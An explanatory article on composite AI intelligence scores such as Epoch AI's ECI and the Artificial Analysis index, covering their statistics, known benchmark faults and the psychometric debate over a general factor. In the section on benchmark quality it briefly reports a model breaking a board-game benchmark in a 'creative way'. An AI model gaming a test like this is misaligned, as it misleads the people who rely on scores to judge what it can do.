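# Do composite intelligence scores for AI models measure a general capability, or can they be gamed like IQ tests?

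## What composite scores claim, and why they are compared to IQ

A composite score summarises an AI model's results on several tests in a single number. Examples include the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, and the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. People use these scores to rank models and follow the field's progress, and some read them as a kind of IQ. Whether that reading is right depends on whether models have anything like a general capability and on how much of a score comes from preparation for the tests.

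### Language models, benchmarks and saturation

A language model is a program that produces text. Developers make one by training a neural network, which has a very large number of adjustable values, to predict the next word in text taken mostly from the internet. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) attributes much of the investment in such models to their steady improvement at this prediction when developers increase the adjustable values, training text and computation in the right proportions. One model can attempt many different tests because a sum, a translation and computer code can all take the form of text to continue.

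A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a benchmark's task and metric from the phenomenon they are meant to represent. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the key.

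Benchmarks become less useful for comparing the best models as their scores approach the maximum. GPQA Diamond consists of 198 multiple-choice science questions that experts got right and at least two in three non-experts got wrong. One question gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and asks which of four energy differences would let a physicist tell them apart. Random guessing earns about 25%. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard lists OpenAI's GPT-3.5 at 30.56% and its GPT-4o of May 2024 at 50.25%. By September 2026, the three best models had 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%, and Vals AI, a model-evaluation company, had stopped running the test on new releases. Fewer than two questions separate the first model from the third. Chance variation for a model near 95% on a test of this length is typically about three questions, so the leaderboard cannot show which of the three is best.

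*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls this condition saturation: a benchmark can no longer reliably distinguish the top models, and their scores are close to the highest yet observed. The paper's index divides the gap between the first and fifth models' scores by the standard error of that gap (the size of difference that chance would typically produce), then converts the result, R, to exp(−R²). The index approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its standard error. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more, which counts as high saturation.

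The figure of "about half" is rough because it depends on how the formula counts questions. To keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, the formula treats a test of n questions as if it had only √n. Applied to Vals AI's table for GPQA Diamond, this gives an index of 0.97, but using the full 198 questions would give 0.64, which is below the cutoff. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full test sizes, the order of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same one of five bands. The ranking of benchmarks from least to most saturated is therefore fairly reliable. Saturation is not necessarily a fault, since it can mean that models have mastered the task.

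Composites are mainly meant to solve this problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, illustrates it with a hard benchmark and an easy one. OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much better than GPT. The much later o1 and o3 would both score close to full marks on WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense. Testers also rarely run every model on every benchmark. The paper's data had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. The ECI uses the overlaps in these scores to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on one scale, so that two models can be compared even if they share no benchmark.

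Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a plain weighted average of nine evaluations, in which knowledge work, coding, science and a general category each count for a quarter. The company calls the result a "helpful synthesis of overall language model intelligence".

A long scale makes it possible to compare how fast different kinds of models improve. Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained 14 points a year on the ECI since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Reasoning models work through a problem in text before they answer. Models without that step gained 6 points a year.

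### What the comparison with IQ involves

Epoch AI makes the comparison itself: "Similar to an IQ test, ECI is designed to capture a broad, underlying capability" that helps with many tasks, rather than skill at particular ones.

An IQ score is a composite too. The current Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, the WAIS-5, derives its Full Scale IQ from seven subtests, including defining words, copying a pattern with blocks, repeating digits in order and transcribing symbols. The subtests matter for what they have in common, since few people care how fast someone transcribes symbols. The same goes for benchmarks. Kearns points out that users care about a system's score on a particular mathematics benchmark only as evidence of whether it can do mathematics well enough to file their taxes.

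An IQ score shows where a person stands among people of the same age. To set the scale for the WAIS-5, its publisher, Pearson, tested 2,020 people aged 16 to 90, in proportions that closely matched the US census (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024, *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?*). The average IQ is set at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, at 15, so about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. Pearson's sample *WAIS-5 Score Report* (2024) gives the example of a 70-year-old woman. Her seven subtest scores, each on a scale where 10 is the middle of her age group, add up to 82. That converts to an IQ of 111, at the 77th percentile, with a 95% confidence interval from 106 to 116. Her score depends on the comparison group. For example, her result in completing visual patterns earns a 12 among people her own age but a 9 among people aged 20 to 34.

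The ECI has no such reference population. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5. It warns that absolute values are meaningless by themselves; only the differences between models are meaningful. An ECI of 150 is therefore not an IQ of 150, though the numbers happen to look alike. Models also do not all take the same tests, as people do with the seven Wechsler subtests. A model needs only four benchmark results to be included in the index.

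Others do put models on the human IQ scale. VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* reproduces a chart from the website AI IQ, on which the leading models gain roughly 60 points in 30 months. Sixty points is four standard deviations, so a gain of that size from the human average would reach a level that about one person in 30,000 attains. A norming sample of 2,020 people would most likely include no one at that level. Epoch AI's comparison to IQ is more modest. It concerns what the index is meant to measure, a capability common to many tasks, and implies nothing about how a model ranks among people.

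Three ideas from the study of human tests recur in any argument about this.

Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores go together, on a scale from −1 to 1. When 186 people took both the old and the new edition of the Wechsler adult test, their IQs correlated at 0.92, so people who ranked high on one nearly always ranked high on the other. If everyone had scored ten points higher on the second test, the correlation would still have been 0.92. Correlations between benchmarks therefore cannot show whether training raised every model's scores by the same amount.

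Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated. Winter and colleagues report that 201 people took the WAIS-5 twice, about a month apart, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.93. A model can also answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so Artificial Analysis gives each model one set of 40 hard science problems five times.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the property it is said to measure. A test can be reliable and still lack it. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so even a consistently high score would not show that a model can do the same mathematics with awkward numbers. Of the 445 articles on language-model benchmarks in their review, 53.4%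 included some evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

A composite score can average out the faults of single benchmarks, but only if their errors point in different directions. Kearns argues that with many separate measurements of mathematical reasoning, the estimate should improve even if each has problems of its own. However, if developers train for most of the well-known benchmarks at once, the errors all raise the scores, and averaging doesn't remove them. Epoch AI grants that "model developers can optimize for high performance on certain benchmarks", and that the index then overestimates the capabilities of some models.

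### The argument in five premises

The argument that a composite score measures general capability depends on five premises, each of which can fail in a different way.

1. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Pairs of benchmarks with unrelated results would count against this, and so would pairs on which gains in one came with losses in the other, as might happen if heavy training in coding regularly cost a model its knowledge of history. Much depends on which models go into the comparison. In a set that runs from very weak to very strong, almost any two benchmarks will correlate. A tougher check looks at models of about the same standing.

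2. One dimension captures most of the differences between models. Positive correlations do not guarantee it: marks in all school subjects can rise together while the pupils still divide into linguists and mathematicians. Ho and colleagues say outright that a single number cannot cleanly capture a model's capabilities, and adopt one for simplicity, so the dispute is over how much it leaves out. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for some domains, and explains that a model may perform on mathematics like one with an ECI of 160 while its general ECI is 155. Small gaps of that sort do little harm. Large and systematic ones would sink the premise, above all if the order of the models reversed from one family of tests to another. People and models differ in just this way, according to *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong: most people do almost perfectly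 on abstract visual puzzles and hardly beat chance on questions like those in GPQA, while many models do the opposite. No single index can put both in the right order. The premise needs such reversals to be rare among the models themselves.

3. That dimension is a capability of the models, and not a by-product of their size, their date or the money spent on them. In a school with pupils from five to fifteen, shoe size correlates with spelling, because both go up with age. Kearns suspects something similar in models, namely that the common factor in benchmark results often stands in for the number of adjustable values in the network. It would count against the premise if the correlations between benchmarks mostly disappeared among models of equal size, age and training cost. Size can of course be a cause of capability, so a link between the two settles nothing. The index has to carry information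 that the size of the model does not already give. Somebody who only wants a forecast could do without this premise, since a stand-in for size may predict perfectly well, but the analogy with intelligence could not.

4. The score still tracks the capability when developers prepare for the tests. Human IQ scores rise with practice and coaching, so the worry is an old one. The telling observation would be a model whose results climb on the benchmarks in the index and stay flat on fresh tasks of the same kind. How damaging this is depends on what the score is for. If all developers prepared equally and gained equally, the ranking of their models would survive, but the yearly rise in the index would overstate progress. If some prepared more than others, the ranking would be wrong as well.

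5. The score predicts what models will do on tasks outside the index. This is what most users want from it, and Artificial Analysis cautions that its own index may not apply directly to every use. The ingredients give some reason for doubt, since fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks. It would count against the premise if models far apart on the index did equally well at new work, or if the composite forecast results on a new benchmark no better than the release date of the model did, or its score on one old benchmark.

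## How a composite score is calculated

Epoch AI calculates the Epoch Capabilities Index by fitting one equation to a large, incomplete table of benchmark results. The Artificial Analysis index is a weighted average. The two methods involve different assumptions.

### The data behind the ECI

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and gives scores for 264 models. The tasks include solving chess puzzles, doing research mathematics, writing stories and repairing real software. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes results for 32 from outside leaderboards and uses developers' own reported scores for 14 older ones, such as GSM8K and WinoGrande. Developers can leave out results that make a model look bad. Epoch AI expects its own runs and the outside leaderboards to limit this bias, because those results are published even when a model does poorly.

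Before fitting anything, Epoch AI adjusts the benchmark scores to make them comparable. It counts random guessing as zero, so on GPQA Diamond, where guessing earns 25%, a raw score of 62.5% becomes 50%. It also lowers the maximum score when a known share of the questions is faulty. The first version of FrontierMath had an error rate of 43% in its three easier tiers and 40% in the hardest one. With 43% of the problems faulty, a model can earn at most 57%, so a raw score of 40% becomes about 70%. This correction assumes that models get no credit on the faulty problems. If a model has several results on one benchmark, for example at different levels of thinking effort, Epoch AI uses the highest, which slightly favors models that have been tested more often.

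Epoch AI's *Methodology* currently requires a model to have at least four rescaled scores between 0.1 and 0.9 to enter the index. If a model qualifies, the index uses all its scores, including those outside that range.

### The equation

The equation comes from item response theory, a family of statistical models that predicts a result from the test-taker's ability and the difficulty and slope of the test. Its original use was in education, to compare students who had sat different exams. There an item is usually a single question, which a student gets right or wrong. In the ECI a whole benchmark counts as one item, because results on individual questions are often unavailable. For any model and benchmark:

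expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

The capability in this equation is the model's ECI. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. As capability rises, the expected score follows an S-curve, which is steep in the middle and almost flat near 0% and 100%. The slope sets how steep the middle is.

Epoch AI illustrates this with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty. Its predicted score on WeirdML is 1/(1 + exp(−4.6 × 0.08)), or 59%. The same formula gives 72% on ARC-AGI.

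| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI therefore clearly distinguishes between models with composite scores near 145, but is almost useless for comparing models near 170, which are expected to score above 99% on it. A model at 170 would still score only about 88% on WeirdML.

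### How the fit compares models that share no benchmark

The equation also works backwards: capability = difficulty + ln(score/(1 − score))/slope. Suppose one model has taken only WeirdML and scored 59%, while another has taken only ARC-AGI and scored 25%. The formula puts the WeirdML model at about 150 and the ARC-AGI model at about 140, so they are ten points apart although they never faced the same question. (In practice, one score each would not get them into the index.)

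The difficulties and slopes in this calculation are estimated from other models' results. If many models have taken the same two tests, their scores show how much harder one test is than the other. Epoch AI likens a model's capability to a chess rating. Chess ratings can compare two players who have never met, through the opponents they have in common. Similarly, a chain of shared benchmarks can be used to compare models that haven't taken the same tests.

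The unknowns must be estimated together, since each capability depends on the difficulties and each difficulty on the capabilities. Ho and colleagues estimated 253 numbers from their 1,324 scores, choosing the values that brought predicted scores closest to actual ones. The current ECI instead uses a Bayesian fit, which starts from a very wide range of possible capabilities and difficulties and works out which combinations are plausible given the scores. The published ECI is the mean of a model's plausible values, with an interval that contains 90% of them. The fit uses no information about release dates, developers or computing power.

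The fit also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. Suppose the typical error on a benchmark is 10 percentage points when the expected score is 50%. Epoch AI's formula then gives an error of 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%. But the S-curve flattens faster than the error shrinks, so on a benchmark with WeirdML's slope, those errors correspond to about 5 ECI points at 50%, 8 at 90% and 25 at 99%. A score near either end is therefore a very imprecise measure of capability, which is a good reason to require four scores away from the ends.

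Benchmarks therefore do not count equally. If ARC-AGI and WeirdML were equally noisy, a score near 50% on ARC-AGI would carry about seven times the weight of a similar score on WeirdML, because weight is proportional to the square of the slope. Nobody sets these weights; a benchmark gets a steep slope and a low noise estimate when its results are consistent with those of the other benchmarks, so the index gives more weight to whatever most of them have in common.

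People still choose which benchmarks to include. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight, even though the questions stayed the same. They also left out random sets of benchmarks 100 times. The estimated yearly progress of the best models stayed mostly between 0.43 and 0.64 units on their scale, compared with 0.55 when all the benchmarks were included. The trend therefore does not depend on just a few benchmarks, though this check cannot detect a bias that most benchmarks share.

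### The two anchors

The fit does not determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding ten points to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, because only the gaps between them matter. Halving all the gaps and doubling all the slopes also leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues fixed the zero point and unit by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. Epoch AI now stretches and shifts the scale so that these two models score 130 and 150. The gap of 20 points represents the same difference in capability as the original gap of 0.84.

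The anchors are fixed by definition, so they have no margin of error, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. Epoch AI may change the anchors later. A model's score can also move when new data arrive, even if its own results have not changed.

### One dimension by assumption

The equation includes only one capability value per model, so the fit returns one number per model whatever the data look like. If half the models were very good at mathematics and very bad at languages, and the other half the reverse, each would still get an ECI. Evidence for a general capability therefore comes from how well the equation predicts the scores, not from the existence of the index.

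In Ho and colleagues' data, the equation accounted for about 86% of the variance. That figure overstates how well a single dimension fits, because some of the variance comes from differences in difficulty between benchmarks, such as FrontierMath being harder than WinoGrande. Within individual benchmarks, the equation accounted for an average of 71% of the variance where there were more than 25 scores and 81% where there were more than 40, which is still a good fit for one number per model.

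The errors have a pattern, however. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, in which models must identify where a picture was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that developers optimise for different things. Principal component analysis allows a more direct check because it does not assume a single dimension.

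### Weights chosen by hand

Artificial Analysis does without an equation of this kind. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 5 of its Intelligence Index on October 27, with these weights:

| Category | Evaluation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase: long business projects | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA: workflows across office software | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf: questions on long professional documents | 5% |
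| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0: changes to real software projects | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0: tasks done by typing commands | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science: scientific research tasks | 15% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset: research-level physics | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience: factual knowledge (10% for accuracy, 5% for not making up answers) | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond: 1,000 difficult reasoning and knowledge questions | 10% |

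Artificial Analysis calculates the index by multiplying each result by its weight and adding the products. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46% on FrontierCode, which has a weight of 0.15, so that result contributes 0.15 × 46, or 6.9 points. AA-Briefcase results must first be converted to percentages because they are Elo ratings, which are based on head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, so a rating of 1,500 counts as 50%.

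The advantage of this method is that anyone can see the weights and disagree with them. The data don't determine that coding should count for exactly a quarter. The choice of weights can affect which model ranks first. Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 58 to 57, scoring four points higher on FrontierCode and four lower on Terminal-Bench-Science. Moving FrontierCode's 15% to Terminal-Bench-Science would lower Opus's score relative to Astra's by 1.2 points, enough to erase a lead of about one point.

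A plain average also doesn't account for difficulty, so the company has to replace tests by hand as models master them. Version 5 added two evaluations, upgraded three and removed three. The physics test now leaves out 30 of its 70 questions because seven leading models solved them in all five attempts. Scores from different versions are therefore not comparable, and the company launched a separate Progress Index to track models over time.

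Version 5 is the first in which most of the index (60%) is based on private test sets or withheld answers. The company says FrontierCode's tasks stay private "to avoid contamination", that is, to keep them out of the data used to train models.

The new version also widened the gap between the best model overall and the best open-weight model (one that its developer lets others download), from 3 points in version 4.3 to 12 in version 5. The open-weight leader, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had not yet been released for download. Open-weight models may have owed more of their earlier scores to public tests. But the new tests are also harder and leave more room for differences between models, and the two totals are not enough to separate these explanations.

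### Whether equal steps are equal

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, objects that the equal steps come from the equation and not from the models. Benchmark results can show that one model is better than another, but the size of the difference depends on the curve that turns scores into capabilities.

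Suppose four models score 27%, 50%, 73% and 88% on a benchmark. On the ECI's S-curve, the three steps between them are equal. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, on which the last step is about a third smaller than the others. The two versions fit their data almost equally well, accounting for 86.4% and 86.8% of the variance, so the data do not show which steps are equal. Lewis notes that IQ has the same weakness. Test makers convert people's ranks to a bell curve, which makes the step from 85 to 100 equal to the step from 130 to 145 by convention.

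Lewis accepts that the choice of curve makes little difference overall, since models' ranks correlate with their ECI scores at about 0.97. The more serious worry is that the tests change along with the models. People design benchmarks to tell current models apart, and many of those introduced since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are especially good at. Lewis found that benchmarks from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. Progress on the ECI sped up at around the same time, so part of that acceleration may come from the new mix of tests.

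The equation can distinguish better models from steeper tests only if every benchmark follows the same S-curve, which is doubtful. Education researchers have a similar problem when they link tests for different school years. Children's progress can seem to speed up or slow down as they get older, depending on the method used. Lewis calls the case about AI far from conclusive, since the fit may have handled the steeper benchmarks correctly.

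Equal steps on the ECI scale do have a definite meaning within the statistical model. A gain of ten points multiplies the odds of success (the expected share of marks gained divided by the share lost) by 2.2 on WeirdML and by 8.2 on ARC-AGI, wherever on the scale the gain occurs. Lewis answers that the odds of success on benchmark questions are still not the same thing as capability. Even if ten points multiplied the odds by the same amount on every benchmark, as in the Rasch model of item response theory, the scale would measure, for example, success at answering mathematics questions, which need not rise at the same rate as skill at mathematics.

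Epoch AI acknowledges that other things people care about may not increase linearly with the ECI. When the index launched, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is how long humans take to do tasks that a model completes about half the time. Under this relationship, linear growth in the ECI corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon.

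The objection hardly matters for ranking models or predicting their benchmark scores. It matters more for the finding that reasoning models have gained 14 points a year and other models 6, because those rates come largely from different parts of the scale and partly from different tests. The gap is too wide for modest stretching of the scale to explain fully, but a change in the mix of tests could account for some of it.

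### The quality of the ingredients

A composite can be no better than its benchmarks, and several of those in the ECI have known faults. In October 2026 Epoch AI launched Benchmark Reviews, a project that audits benchmarks and classes them as "verified", "flawed" or "not enough info". Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, presents it as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. The newsletter also reports that GPT-6 Astra found a creative way to break Epoch AI's board-game benchmark, which is part of the ECI.

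Faulty questions distort a score most when nobody has noticed them. If 40% of a test's problems are broken, a model that solves all the others scores 60%. Without a correction, the equation would place that model only slightly above the test's difficulty, even though it solved every problem that could be solved. Epoch AI can correct FrontierMath because it knows the error rate, but no such figure exists for many benchmarks.

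Coding tests have had similar trouble. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. The ECI doesn't include that benchmark, but it does include the related SWE-bench Verified, where an earlier OpenAI investigation found fundamental problems with design and contamination.

Saturated benchmarks such as GPQA Diamond, which remains in the index, are a smaller problem for the ECI than for a plain average, because scores near the top of the S-curve have little influence on a model's ECI. These benchmarks still help to place weaker models.

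Scores also depend on how the test is run. In an Epoch AI comparison described by The Decoder, one model scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA Diamond, depending on the settings. If that benchmark's slope lies between those of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, the difference amounts to between two and five ECI points on that test alone.

### The leading scores

Claude Fable 5 had the highest ECI in Epoch AI's data from September 1, 2026, at 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. GPT-5.5 Pro followed at 161.7, Claude Opus 5 at 161.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 161.1. These gaps are much smaller than the intervals, so the order of the four is uncertain. The data predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Epoch AI's trend line, extended to early December, gives about 169 for the best model, with a 90% range from 165 to 175.

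When version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index launched in late October, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol at 55. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 50 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. The best models already available for download, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, each scored 32.

The leading scores come from models running at high or maximum effort. At low effort, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 instead of 58 and cost about a tenth as much per task. That is one point below the score of Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model from the same company, at maximum effort.

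## The general factor in human tests and its rival explanations

The idea that one dimension lies behind many different test scores comes from psychology, where researchers have argued about it for more than a century. They agree on most of the statistics but not on whether a general factor causes people to do well on tests or merely summarises how people who do well on one test tend to do well on the others.

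### Spearman's finding

The English psychologist Charles Spearman compared pupils' standing in ordinary school subjects with their musical talent and their ability to tell apart two nearly identical tones. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, reported these correlations:

| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
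| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All 15 correlations are positive. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and hundreds of later studies have found it. Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, describe it as perhaps the most replicated result in psychology.

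Spearman also noticed a pattern in the sizes of the correlations. The correlations of Classics with French, English and music are each about 1.2 times those of mathematics with the same subjects. A single common factor would produce a constant ratio like this. Suppose each test has a fixed loading, a number for how strongly it is tied to the factor, and the tests have nothing else in common. The correlation between any two tests is then the product of their loadings, so dividing one row of the table by another gives the same ratio in every column. Pitch fits less well, with a ratio of about 1.5.

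The encyclopedia article *g factor psychometrics* (doc.surf) gives the loadings for Spearman's table as 0.96 for Classics, 0.88 for French, 0.80 for English, 0.75 for mathematics, 0.67 for pitch and 0.65 for music. Multiplying these six loadings in pairs reproduces all 15 correlations to within 0.06. The square of a loading is the share of a test's variance that the factor accounts for, and this share averages 63% across the six tests.

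Spearman's own estimates were higher because he corrected for measurement errors, which make correlations look weaker than they are. To check the correction, he had a man and a woman shoot at the same series of numbered bands on a target. Their hits correlated at only 0.52 because both often missed. Two rounds by the man correlated at 0.74, and two by the woman at 0.36. Dividing 0.52 by √(0.74 × 0.36) gives 1.00, the correct value because both had aimed at the same bands. With this correction, Spearman attributed 99% of the differences in Classics to the common factor, but only 49% in music and 19% in judging weights.

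He also found an exception. Two Latin exercises had something in common that two French exercises lacked, and the general factor could not explain it. Later researchers found many such clusters, for example among verbal tests and among spatial tests. Modern models of human intelligence usually have a general factor, called g, above several narrower abilities.

### How to extract a general factor

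Principal component analysis first rescales each test to have a variance of 1. The first principal component is the weighted sum of these rescaled scores that varies most from person to person, given that the squares of the weights must add up to 1. A test's loading is its correlation with the component, and the component's share of the total variance is its own variance divided by the number of tests.

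The arithmetic is easy if every pair of K tests has the same correlation, r. All the weights are then equal, and the component's share of the variance is

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

For ten tests that correlate at 0.4, that is (1 + 9 × 0.4)/10, or 46%. Each test has a loading of √0.46, or 0.68. Other choices of tests give other shares:

| Correlation between tests | 5 tests | 10 tests | 20 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
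| 0 | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 36% | 28% | 24% |
| 0.4 | 52% | 46% | 43% |
| 0.6 | 68% | 64% | 62% |

A short set of tests gets a larger share than a long one, even if its tests are no more alike. Part of this is an artefact of the method, because the component also picks up some of the variation specific to each test. Factor analysis, which models only what the tests have in common, gives 40% for a set of any length with correlations of 0.4. Choosing more similar tests also raises the share. Replacing half of a varied battery with near-copies of one of its tests could make the general factor look stronger without any change in the people tested.

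A large first component is also weak evidence for a single dimension unless the second component is small. If five verbal and five spatial tests have correlations of 0.6 within each group and 0.24 between the groups, the first component again accounts for 46% of the variance. But the second component, which separates verbal from spatial skill, accounts for another 22%, compared with 6% when all the correlations are 0.4.

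In people, g typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in intelligence tests, according to Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021) in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*. Kovacs and Conway point out that whenever all the correlations between tests are positive, a pattern called the positive manifold, it is mathematically possible to extract a general factor on which every test loads positively. Finding g is therefore not a separate discovery from the positive manifold.

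### Whether different tests give the same factor

The choice of tests affects the general factor's share, so it could also affect which factor emerges. A battery heavy on vocabulary might produce one general factor and a battery of puzzles another. *Just one g* (Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues, 2004) tested this with 436 adults, mostly twins raised apart and their relatives and spouses. The participants took 42 tests from three batteries by different researchers. One battery leaned towards verbal knowledge and inductive reasoning, another leaned towards visual patterns, and the third was the Wechsler adult test of the time.

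The researchers estimated the narrower abilities and the general factor separately for each of the three batteries. The general factors correlated with one another at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00.

Some agreement between batteries is automatic. If all tests correlate at 0.4, the plain totals of two separate ten-test batteries correlate at 0.87, and the totals of longer batteries correlate even closer to 1. But Johnson and colleagues compared the factors after removing what was peculiar to single tests, and that comparison could have shown a much weaker correlation. In the example above, the verbal and spatial factors correlate at only 0.4. The near-perfect correlation they found is therefore good evidence that broad batteries converge on the same thing.

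The finding comes from one unusually varied sample, with a standard deviation of 19.8 IQ points where 15 is normal. *Still just 1 g* (2008) replicated it with five batteries. Floyd (2013) cautions that tests used in practice, which typically measure g and the narrower abilities with ten tasks or fewer, may give somewhat different general factors.

Johnson and colleagues also stress how much the general factor leaves unexplained. Loadings ranged from 0.85, for working out relationships in a family tree, to 0.31, for tracing a path through a grid of dots. The factor accounted for perhaps half of the variation in ability. Some of the rest reflected specific skills, such as memory span and facility with numbers, which also showed up in more than one battery.

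### What g predicts

The general factor would be of little interest if it appeared only in test scores. Kaufman (2012) compared the general factor in cognitive tests with the general factor in tests of school achievement, such as reading and mathematics. The two correlated at 0.83 on average, ranging from 0.77 to 0.94, and the correlation generally grew stronger with age. This is very high, but both factors come from test scores, and some cognitive tests draw on things that schools teach. School grades are a more independent outcome. Roth and colleagues (2015) pooled the results of many studies and found that grades correlated with intelligence at 0.54 after statistical corrections.

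Researchers disagree about how well general mental ability predicts job performance. Schmidt and Hunter's influential 1998 review put the correlation at 0.51, but in 2022 Sackett and colleagues revised it to 0.31. Squaring these correlations shows that ability accounts for about a quarter of the variance in performance on the first estimate and a tenth on the second.

Most of the gap comes from a correction. Employers can observe the performance only of people they have hired. If they hired high scorers, the remaining scores are bunched together, which weakens the correlation, so Schmidt and Hunter adjusted it upward. Sackett and colleagues objected that many of the studies had tested people who already held their jobs, and whose scores were probably not much more bunched than applicants' scores. In such cases a large upward correction isn't justified. Job performance is also hard to measure,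 and many studies rely on supervisors' ratings. The lower estimate seems safer, though it still gives the tests some predictive value.

Scores are also fairly stable over a lifetime. An article in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that about half the variance in intelligence persists from age 11 to about 80.

### Factors without a single cause

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes "psychometric g", a statistical summary of test scores, from "psychological g", a single capacity that causes them. The evidence so far establishes psychometric g, but it doesn't show that a single capacity causes the scores.

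In *Factors of mental and physical abilities*, dynomight (2021) looked at correlations between physical tests, such as grip strength and pull-ups, among male college students in Michigan. Most were positive and none were negative. It makes sense to call some people fitter than others without supposing that one organ or bodily quantity causes these correlations. Psychologists have proposed at least three ways in which mental test scores could also correlate without a single underlying cause.

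**Sampling.** Godfrey Thomson made the first of these proposals in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916), using dice to simulate test scores. Each imaginary boy's score on a test was the total of a set of dice, and some dice counted towards several tests. There were ten tests and 145 dice for each boy. Of these dice, 109 counted in only one test and none counted in more than five, so there was no general factor. Thomson and his students threw the dice for 36 boys, and the resulting scores met Spearman's criterion for a general factor. Thomson had chosen the overlaps deliberately, but his point was that scores could meet the criterion without a general factor. He concluded only that the existence of general ability remained an open question.

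In his later work the overlaps arise by chance. Each test draws on a random selection from a large pool of small mental elements, which Thomson called bonds. Suppose there are 100 independent elements of equal importance, and one test uses 60 of them and another 40. Each of the first test's 60 elements has a 40% chance of being in the second test too, so the tests share 24 on average. Their correlation is the number shared divided by the geometric mean of the two totals:

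24 / √(60 × 40) = 0.49

A single general factor with loadings of √0.6 (0.77) and √0.4 (0.63) gives the same correlation of 0.49. This match holds for every pair of tests, so the whole correlation table has the proportions that impressed Spearman. Different test batteries would also yield the same general factor, as Johnson and colleagues found. Yet there may be no element that all the tests use. If ten tests each draw on 40 of the 100 elements, the chance that even one element appears in all ten is about 1%.

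*Measuring mental capacity*, a later paper that fits Thomson's model to test scores, calls the two accounts "statistically indistinguishable", although they imply very different things about the brain.

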